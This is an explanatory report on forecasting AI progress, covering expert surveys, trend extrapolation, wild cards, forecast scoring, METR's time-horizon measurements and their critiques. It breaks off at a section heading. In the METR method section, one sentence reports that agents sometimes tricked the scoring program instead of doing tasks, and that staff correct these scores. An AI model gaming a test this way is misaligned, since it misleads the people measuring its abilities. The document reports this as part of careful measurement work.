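# Forecasting the future of AI: what expert surveys, trend extrapolation and scenarios can support

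## Trends, disruptors and wild cards: how a claim about AI's future is built

AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, when, and what will follow. It is about as old as AI research. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that by 2000 computers would pass for human in about 30% of short typed conversations, and researchers, journalists and company heads have made dated predictions ever since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organisation RAND, observes that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment.

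Forecasting methods are broadly either statistical, computing a result from past data, or judgemental, asking people what they think. Gruetzemacher's survey of the field, *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), notes that statistical methods do badly where data are scarce, uncertainty is large or the system is complex. Forecasts of advanced AI tend to face all three problems at once, so most mix measurement with judgement, and an outsider often cannot tell how much of each was used.

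### The parts of a claim

A claim such as "AI will do a month of expert work by the end of 2028" depends on a measured trend, an assumption that the trend will continue, an inference from what was measured to real work, and a view of what could upset the forecast. A reader may accept some of these and reject others.

A trend is a direction of change over time in something people can observe repeatedly. For this claim, the obvious candidate is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR tracks, mostly on software tasks. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which an AI system succeeds about half the time. Gruetzemacher lists three conditions for a good indicator: it should measure how well the technology performs its function, it should apply to older technologies as well as new ones, and there should be enough data to compute its past values. A count of AI patents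 would not measure performance, and an exam on which every older system scores zero would provide no past trend to extend.

Trend extrapolation projects a quantity forward by assuming that it will keep changing as it has in the past. Gruetzemacher reports that this assumption is often correct, and that studies of past technology forecasts found statistical methods more accurate than the alternatives. In those studies, computers and autonomous systems were among the most predictable subjects. But the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whom Gruetzemacher quotes, say that for AI "simply extrapolating past trends will be misleading".

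Part of the disagreement is over what drives the trend. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, separate "grind", meaning progress that comes from money and many people's steady work, from "insight", meaning progress that depends on a new idea. Grind is fairly predictable because it averages out over thousands of engineers. Their main example is Moore's law, the long exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip. It is much harder to predict when an insight will come. They illustrated this with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, and took its age as a hint that a solution was probably not close. Extrapolating AI progress therefore relies on an unstated premise that what remains is mostly grind, and forecasters ought to argue for it.

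Armstrong and Sotala also suggest finding such premises by imagining that history had gone slightly differently in some respect that the model ignores, and asking whether the trend would still have held. Moore's law did well on this test because it seemed to need little more than a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes.

The step from measure to real work is the easiest to overlook. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR notes that the tasks behind its original time horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. A working month is about 160 hours, twenty times as long, so the sample claim extends well beyond the range anyone had measured. A month in a job also differs from a test task in that it involves vague instructions, colleagues, and goals that change along the way. The phrase "will do" is ambiguous too. Sarma and colleagues distinguish technical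 capability from operational deployment, and both from the transformation of society. A system could be capable of the work years before any employer uses it for that work.

### Extrapolating an exponential

Many quantities in AI grow by a roughly constant percentage in each period, which makes the growth exponential. The usual formula is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the value today, t is the time elapsed and d is the doubling time. When t equals d the quantity has doubled, and when t equals 2d it has quadrupled. On a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis the curve becomes a straight line, which is why forecasters so often draw it that way. To find when the quantity reaches some target H, turn the formula round:

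t = d × log₂(H/H₀)

Suppose that today's horizon is 8 hours and the target is a month-long task of 160 hours. The target is 20 times longer, which is about 4.3 doublings (log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3). In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and about 131 days for the period since 2023. At the slower rate, the target is about 850 days away, or two years and four months. At the faster rate, it is about 565 days away, or a little over a year and a half. Both figures come from the same measurements and differ only in how far back the forecaster looks.

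Errors in the starting value and in the doubling time, d, affect the forecast differently. If the true starting value is 4 hours rather than 8, the target will be reached one doubling time later than forecast, however distant it is. An error in d lengthens or shortens the entire wait, so it shifts the forecast date more for distant targets.

### Disruptors, wild cards and weak signals

A disruptor is a foreseeable kind of development that changes a trend's slope or level. The word goes back to the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who in 1995 described "disruptive innovation", in which a new product creates a market and eventually upsets an older one. In AI forecasting, the term also covers laws, wars and chip shortages.

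The formula shows why slope and level need separate treatment. A new training method that permanently halved the doubling time would change the slope, and in the example above would cut the wait at the slower growth rate from 850 days to 425. A one-off improvement that doubled the horizon but left the growth rate alone would raise the level, and would shorten that 850-day wait by one doubling time, 196.5 days. If a legal halt froze progress for a year and growth then resumed at its old pace, every later date would be delayed by a year.

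A wild card is an event that people consider improbable but that would have large effects if it happened. The term comes from card games, where a wild card takes whatever value its holder chooses. It entered futures studies, the systematic study of possible futures, through *Wild Cards: A Multinational Perspective*, which the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies published in 1992 with the French consultancy BIPE Conseil and the Institute for the Future. This account comes from the Copenhagen institute's own guide *Using the future*, from the time of the COVID-19 pandemic, which dates the institute's work on the method to 1990 at the latest. Some outside support comes from *The Road to 2012* (1993), a report for the US Coast Guard in which the American futurist John Petersen, who later made the term popular, thanked the Copenhagen institute for permission to use its wild cards.

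Any particular wild card is unlikely, but there are many of them, and the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies expects at least one in every decade. For example, if fifty independent events each have a 2% chance of happening within ten years, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. A forecaster who dismisses each event as too unlikely to matter will be far too confident that none will happen.

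Some wild cards are preceded by weak signals, which *Weak Signals in Organizational Futures Learning* (Hiltunen, 2010) briefly defines as the first signs of emerging issues. Few people notice these signs at the time. The management theorist Igor Ansoff developed the idea in the 1970s because ordinary strategic planning coped with gradual change but failed when something abrupt happened. *Wild Cards* (Silva, 2013), a review of this literature, describes a method that combines imagining wild cards with scanning for weak signals that one of them is coming. The method works better when it starts from a possible event, because the signs that would precede a named event are fairly easy to list. It works less well when it starts from a stray piece of odd news, which could point to almost anything or to nothing.

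Whether an event is a disruptor or a wild card depends on whether the forecaster had already considered it. Suppose two people both expect month-long AI work by 2028. One has put a 10% chance on a year-long government ban on large training runs and widened the forecast to allow for it. The other never thought of a ban. The same ban would be a disruptor for the first forecaster and a wild card for the second. Published lists are also inconsistent. The Copenhagen institute classes a true self-driving car as a disruptive innovation and a breakthrough in fusion power as a wild card, and it counts pandemics as wild cards while calling them well-known threats. Hiltunen went through the examples in the literature and found that many events labelled wild cards were gradual changes.

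When a forecast fails, "nobody could have foreseen it" is a convenient excuse. Writers on foresight call an event a "black elephant" if many people predict it but decision-makers dismiss it as unlikely and later describe it as unforeseeable. Forecasters can guard against this excuse by listing possible disruptors beforehand, with probabilities.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecast can be scored only if it can be resolved, which means settled by a stated rule once the outcome is known. The claim "AI will do a month of expert work by the end of 2028" has no such rule. A resolvable version might ask whether, by 31 December 2028, any AI system will have completed at least half of a named set of tasks that each took qualified people 160 hours, as judged by a named body. This version is narrower and loses some of what made the original interesting, a trade-off that most forecasting questions involve.

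Forecasters who give a single date usually have a range of dates in mind, and they may choose that date in different ways. Suppose someone puts the chance that the question resolves "yes" at 10% in 2027, 25% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, with the remaining 35% spread thinly over later years and "never". The modal forecast, the single most likely year, is 2028, even though this person thinks there is a 75% chance that it won't happen that year. The median forecast, the year by which the total chance of "yes" reaches 50%, is 2030, since the total is 47% at the end of 2029 and 57% a year later. A headline could give either 2028 or 2030 as this person's prediction.

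Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

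Suppose Ada and Ben forecast the same ten events. Ada gives each a 70% chance and Ben gives each 95%. Seven happen.

| Forecaster | Stated probability | Penalty if the event happens | Penalty if it does not | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| Always 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ben favored the correct outcome on seven of ten questions but scored worse than someone who answered 50% every time, because squaring the errors makes confident mistakes count heavily. Ada is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help tell which events will happen. A forecaster who gave 90% to the seven events that happened and 20% to the other three would have scored 0.02.

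Scores of this kind need many resolved questions, and long-range AI forecasting has few. A forecast of the year machines will match people at everything resolves only once, perhaps decades later. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Good scores on short-range questions are some evidence of a forecaster's skill, but that skill may not carry over to long-range questions.

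### Probabilities or preparation

Some forecasting exercises aim to put probabilities on outcomes, using a quantitative model or expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting numerical judgements from people with relevant knowledge. The oldest well-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. A group of experts answers a questionnaire anonymously, sees a summary of everyone's answers and comments, and then answers again, for two or more rounds. Anonymity is meant to keep senior or loud participants from swaying the rest. However, Gruetzemacher found that much of the research on Delphi had used students as subjects, and that nobody had assessed its accuracy on technology forecasts. Another procedure, the Cooke method, asks experts some questions with known answers and gives more weight to those who do well on them.

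Other exercises aim to prepare people for several plausible futures without choosing among them. In scenario planning, a group writes a small set of contrasting accounts of the future and tests its plans against each. The Copenhagen institute says that scenarios can never be predictions. Sarma and colleagues point out that military planners, similarly, may argue about how likely a given attack is but do not wait for agreement before working out a response.

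Planning scenarios and forecasts are both legitimate, but they call for different criticism. A scenario with only a 5% chance of coming true is still worth considering if the plan would fail badly in that case, but a forecast that gave the same outcome a 60% chance would be seriously wrong. Sarma and colleagues note that knowing an event has a 20% chance tells a decision-maker little about whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They therefore recommend conditional questions, such as what happens to the timeline if investment halves or a treaty comes into force.

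### The early record

For most of AI's history, people who predicted dates for AI followed none of these practices. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala studied such predictions using a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950, which researchers at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI) had collected. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human-level ability. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, taking the midpoint where the predictor had given a range.

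Predicted dates for AI often differed by fifty years. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala labelled "expert", 21 fell in that window, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert". Fifteen predictions whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. There was little support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the predictor's expected death. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive. They explained this with findings from psychology that expert judgement is poor where feedback is slow or absent, as it is for someone who predicts AI in twenty years and must wait that long to learn whether the prediction was right.

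The comparison of experts with non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each prediction was justified. One of its categories, "expert authority", covered both experts who gave no reasons and laypeople who cited experts. Exactly 62 entries had that label. Several people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala both agreed, and Sotala (2016), in a post of the same title, added that Grace could catch the error because the data were public.

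Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. "AGI researchers" here are people working towards artificial general intelligence, meaning machines whose abilities are comparable to a human's in all areas.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
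| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, though Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". The differences don't show which group was right. People who believe that general AI is close may be more likely to choose to work on it.

AI Impacts, in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, cut the 95 predictions to 65 by removing duplicates, entries that were not about general AI, and whole surveys that had each been counted as one prediction. Counting surveys this way mattered because a 1970s survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie covered about ten times as many people as all the known public predictions from before 1980, and most of its respondents did not expect human-level AI by 2014. The record of failed early predictions also partly reflects who chose to speak. AI Impacts found that dates from surveys tend to be about a decade later than those in public statements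 by similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to announce them.

The predictions were also ambiguously worded. Armstrong's midpoint rule could give dates fifty years apart for "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", although the speakers may have meant the same thing. Later analysts cannot fix this, because the predictors never said what would count as a correct prediction.

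The finding that predictions cluster around twenty years ahead still holds, but less strongly. The cluster appears in Armstrong's new sorting for every group except "others", and AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 were for dates about equally far ahead, as one would expect if the date kept receding. But most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other, which is a short period for checking whether the date recedes. The point about feedback, which never depended on the faulty column, holds up best. Armstrong and Sotala advised breaking the problem into parts and making interim predictions that could be checked.

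## METR's time horizon: extrapolating a single trend

Armstrong and Sotala asked forecasters for interim predictions that others could check, and since March 2025 METR's time horizon has made such checks possible. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures successive AI models on tasks of the same kind, so anyone who extrapolates the trend can start checking the forecast within months. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis, mentions that the *New York Times* compared METR's chart to Moore's law and that the chart helped win support for slowing AI development. Unlike a transistor count, however, a time horizon is an estimate that depends on which tasks METR chose, whom it timed and what curve it fitted.

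### How METR measures a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. METR announced the first results in March 2025, and the revised paper covers models up to OpenAI's o3, released that April.

The paper uses 170 tasks. Of these, 66 are single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, 97 are mostly self-contained software problems of between one minute and 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems of eight hours each. A program scores every answer. The range is wide:

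| Time for a skilled person | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data to another format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing code for a graphics chip |

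METR paid people to do these tasks and timed them. They were professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and they made more than 800 attempts lasting 2,529 hours in all. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. On the tasks of a minute or more, 272 of the 558 attempts failed and were excluded. METR had no usable times for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated those lengths themselves.

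AI agents then try the same tasks. An agent is a model plus a "scaffold", the software that lets the model run commands and see the results. Kwa and colleagues ran each agent about eight times on each task and marked every run as a success or failure. For tasks with a graded score, the pass mark is roughly the score a competent person achieved. METR's staff also look for runs where the agent tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work, and correct those scores.

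The next step is to fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near 100% success on very short tasks to near zero on very long ones. It can take this form:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because when t equals h, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Fitting success against the logarithm of human time means that equal multiples of time count as equal steps, since the curve depends on the ratio t/h.

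The 80% horizon is the task length t at which the same curve gives p = 80%, which requires (t/h)^b = 1/4. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and a b of about 0.86 makes them five times shorter. With that b, an agent with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes, as o3 had in the paper, would have an 80% horizon of 22 minutes. It would succeed on about 98% of one-minute tasks and 22% of eight-hour tasks.

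Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and drew the best-fitting straight line. The slope gives the doubling time. The earlier steps don't use the release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the method does not build in exponential growth. To see how far chance could have moved the slope, Kwa and colleagues repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from their data.

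Readers often take a horizon to mean more than it does. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts new values, explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is an average across tasks. When METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems also do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

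### The published values

In the paper, the horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the announcement for general readers, suggested that agents often struggle more with stringing many actions together than with single steps. A reading of failed runs fits this. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating a failed action in 12 of 31 failures, while OpenAI's later model o1 did so in only 2 of 32. But o1, whose failures were on harder tasks, gave up too early in 16 of them, compared with 8 for GPT-4.

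Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also noticed that o3 lay well above the line, a first hint that growth had sped up.

In January 2026 METR replaced the task suite. Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, 31 of them eight hours or longer, up from 14. METR re-estimated 14 models on it. The long-run doubling time hardly moved, but the recent ones did:

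| Task suite | Models since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 196 days (162–223) | 165 days (129–211) | 109 days |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 197 days | 131 days (107–161) | 89 days |

AI progress had not changed between the two rows. On the new tasks, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A forecaster who uses the rate since 2023 therefore gets a wait about a fifth shorter with the new software tasks than with the old ones, though both sets are reasonable.

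The update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), included tasks much longer than any in the earlier suites, as well as more open-ended ones. Its doubling time is about 3.6 months, which is equivalent to tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold for a seven-month doubling time. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a commentary on the January figures, had already argued for the tenfold rate but forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The November doubling time does not show that slowdown yet.

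Estimates for single models are much less precise than the doubling times. These are the 50% horizons from Time Horizon 1.1, with an estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 that Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported in March:

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
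| o3 (April 2025) | 2 hours | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The upper limit for Opus 4.6 is twelve times the lower one because the suite had almost no tasks that were too hard for it. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, the data barely constrain the task length at which its success rate would drop to half. The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

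On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite. According to Nguyen and Fithian, the original chart ends with that model. For stronger models, the old suite can support a rough lower limit on the time horizon but not a specific estimate.

### One extrapolation and two checks

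In May 2026 the 80% horizon was 3 hours 6 minutes, or 186 minutes. To reach an 8-hour working day, or 480 minutes, it would have to grow by a factor of 2.58, which is about 1.37 doublings (log₂ 2.58 ≈ 1.37). That would take 9.6 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and 4.9 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, giving dates of late February 2027 and early October 2026 respectively.

By November METR's own doubling time was the faster of the two, which favors October. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), by Ramez Naam, a technology writer who thinks people take the chart far too seriously, gives an indirect reading for a later date. It converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single number, into METR-style horizons. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the conversion gives 26.7 hours at 80% success. That is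 over three times the 8-hour target, a month before even the faster trend would have reached it. A value that far outside the range METR trusts is not a reliable estimate, but it does suggest that the 80% horizon on METR's kind of task had passed 8 hours by the autumn, and that the seven-month rate was too slow.

An earlier forecast supports the same conclusion. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, predicted how long the longest 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. The leading model's horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra chose a higher median of 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Weeks later, Opus 4.6's horizon was estimated at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally,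 but wrote in March that the forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

Opus 4.6 came about ten months after o3, which had a time horizon of two hours. A seven-month doubling time would predict a horizon of about 5.4 hours for Opus 4.6, at the very bottom of the model's confidence interval. A 3.6-month doubling time would predict about 14 hours, close to the central estimate. People who in early 2025 extrapolated the trend since 2019 were right that growth would continue but probably underestimated its rate.

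### How far the trend depends on the method

A reanalysis helps to explain why the slope deserves more trust than the level. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, but it often comes from a few successful attempts or a guess. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November 2026, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

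The horizons themselves changed much more, and their confidence intervals widened by 14%. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because leaving those attempts out makes tasks look quicker than they are. If the workers METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical workers by as much as individuals usually differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

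If all the task times are wrong by the same factor, all the horizons are wrong by that factor too. On a logarithmic chart, this moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. Kwa and colleagues similarly said in 2025 that they were more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon.

A forecaster still needs a starting value, though. If the true 80% horizon in May 2026 was 2.3 times the published one, it was already 7 hours and would have reached 8 within three weeks on the faster trend. If it was 2.3 times lower than published, it was 81 minutes and, doubling every seven months, would reach 8 hours 18 months later, in November 2027. For a target so close, the stable doubling time does little to narrow that range of dates.

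METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, which could distort the slope of its trend. If so, they would have finished long tasks faster than a typical professional, METR would be understating the horizons of recent models in particular, and true growth would be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian doubt a more basic assumption behind METR's logistic curve, that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. They instead estimate the relationship from the data using item response theory, a statistical method that exam designers use to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of candidates together. In their model, each of the 228 tasks has its own difficulty for AI, and a flexible curve links difficulty to human time. The fitted curve was close to a straight line over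 most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted success better than METR's on data held back from the fitting.

This weakens the evidence for fast growth in 2023 and 2024, when leading models were crossing the flat stretch. It affects the recent trend less, because the central estimates still doubled about every four months from o3 to Opus 4.6, both of which have horizons well above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian question what a given jump means, but they do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. They recommend checking the curve of difficulty against time whenever METR adds longer tasks, since the straight line might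 bend again at those lengths.

The choice of tasks matters more than any of these refinements. Kwa and colleagues also applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects. For models from 2024, they found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks over the same period. They suspected that the benchmark's time estimates, meant to reflect people who know the code well, were too low for the easier problems, which would make growth look too fast. Even so, a twofold difference in growth rate between two sets of software tasks is a reason for caution about extending either trend to law, medicine or management. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, but with time horizons of very different lengths. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of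 magnitude.

### Tasks that need judgement

A program can check the answer to every task described so far. Such tasks are also the easiest for AI companies to train on, because reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, requires a way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. A measure built from checkable tasks could therefore rise faster than models' ability to do work whose quality is a matter of opinion.

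The November 2026 update addressed this with tasks from AI research that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

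Newer models still improved at designing tests. METR rated models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But a design can apparently just meet METR's bar and still be of no use to the people who would have to run it. Two grades a year apart are also too few to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish, which leaves forecasters without a trend to extrapolate where they most need one.

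In 2025, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, whether resources were limited and whether the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But success rates rose at a similar pace on messier and less messy tasks, with no sign of a plateau on the messier ones. This is some evidence that messiness lowers agents' performance without slowing their improvement. It is weak evidence about ordinary jobs, since even the messiest tasks in the suite came with instructions and an automatic score.

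Ordinary work is harder for AI than the tasks in METR's suite. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's own capabilities index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, though two of Anthropic's Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data center.

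### Naam's objection

Naam argues that data from inside AI companies now show how long a task AI can do in real work, and that such tasks are far shorter than the METR chart suggests. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, the horizon implied by the chart is 33 times as long as the one OpenAI sees internally for the same model, and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models on 1 September, which the conversion put at 26.7 hours, the ratios are 133 and 177, which correspond to internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict, so the gap is widening.

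OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November, is the main source for these claims and supports their direction. OpenAI reported that its models do worse on tasks that employees assign them than on METR's original suite. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering*, OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The 50% horizon on those tasks must then be around two or three hours. Opus 4.6, a model from February, already had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours on METR's tasks. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79% of checks on training runs but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

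Naam's choice of the 80% level makes the gap look larger than it would at 50%. A 50% horizon of two or three hours and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes can both be right only if success falls very slowly as tasks get longer. If the 46% is treated as the success rate at three hours, the logistic formula gives a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, which is eleven times the 80% horizon. On METR's suite the ratio was four to six.

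We would expect a curve this flat if some assigned tasks were impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a file the agent couldn't access or instructions that made no sense. Suppose 15% of tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the agent must then succeed on 94% of the possible ones. On the METR-like curve described earlier, with b at 0.86, the 94% horizon is 25 times shorter than the 50% horizon, whereas the 80% horizon is only five times shorter. The impossible tasks would therefore make the measured 80% horizon five times too short. Naam discusses this objection, and nobody outside the companies knows the true share of impossible tasks.

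The two sides may also be timing different people. METR times people who are new to the code, and says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as taking a new hire or freelancer two hours. When Kwa and colleagues tested agents on real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents' success matched predictions based on the contractors' times but fell short of those based on the maintainers' times. If OpenAI measures its tasks by how long its own researchers would take, that difference alone could reduce the same-model ratio from 33 to somewhere between 2 and 7. The ratios of 133 and 177 also compare OpenAI's and Google's internal results with the best models from any company, so they partly measure how far those two companies are behind the leader.

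Still, a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an employee's 12-hour assignment, although the chart is popularly read that way. For an employer deciding what to delegate today, OpenAI's 46% is a better guide than METR's figures. Even OpenAI's more optimistic statements are qualified. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" for tasks including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, but only well-defined ones and under human direction.

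The claim about growth is more serious for forecasting, because a constant gap would only delay the dates. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a 33-fold gap equals about five doublings, or a year and a half. If horizons on real work are growing more slowly than METR's, the delay will keep getting longer. Naam's evidence for slower growth covers four months at one company, and the tasks changed as the models did. OpenAI wrote in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. As people hand over harder tasks of the same nominal length, the measured horizon will grow more slowly than the agents' ability. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks. Running each new model on a fixed set of old employee assignments would show how much of the slow growth comes from the models and how much from the harder work.

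## Breaks in the trend: the 2024 acceleration and the 2026 pauses

Forecasts made in early 2025 using METR's seven-month doubling time were too low because growth had sped up in 2024 to a doubling every four months. The two rates give similar results over a few months but very different ones over two years. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025, doubling every seven months leads to about 11 hours in February 2027 (2^(24/7) ≈ 10.8), while doubling every four months leads to 64 hours (2^(24/4)).

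METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, so its chart alone cannot show whether AI progress sped up more broadly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a wider range of tests.

### A common scale for many benchmarks

Most AI benchmarks are informative for only a few years. Early models score close to zero, later ones score close to 100%, and neither result helps to rank them. The ECI joins many benchmarks into one long scale, using the same family of statistical methods that Nguyen and Fithian applied to METR's tasks. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The predicted score is

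score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. It can place different benchmarks on one scale because some models have been tested on several of them, and a model's scores on an easy benchmark and a hard one show how far apart the two are in difficulty. If a is 0.1, a model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%, one ten points higher scores 73%, and one twenty points higher scores 88%.

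Epoch chose the index's scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 doesn't mean 15% more capability than 130. The index and METR's chart are both based on tests in subjects that AI companies train for, so scores on both could start rising faster together even if other abilities did not.

### Locating the change of slope

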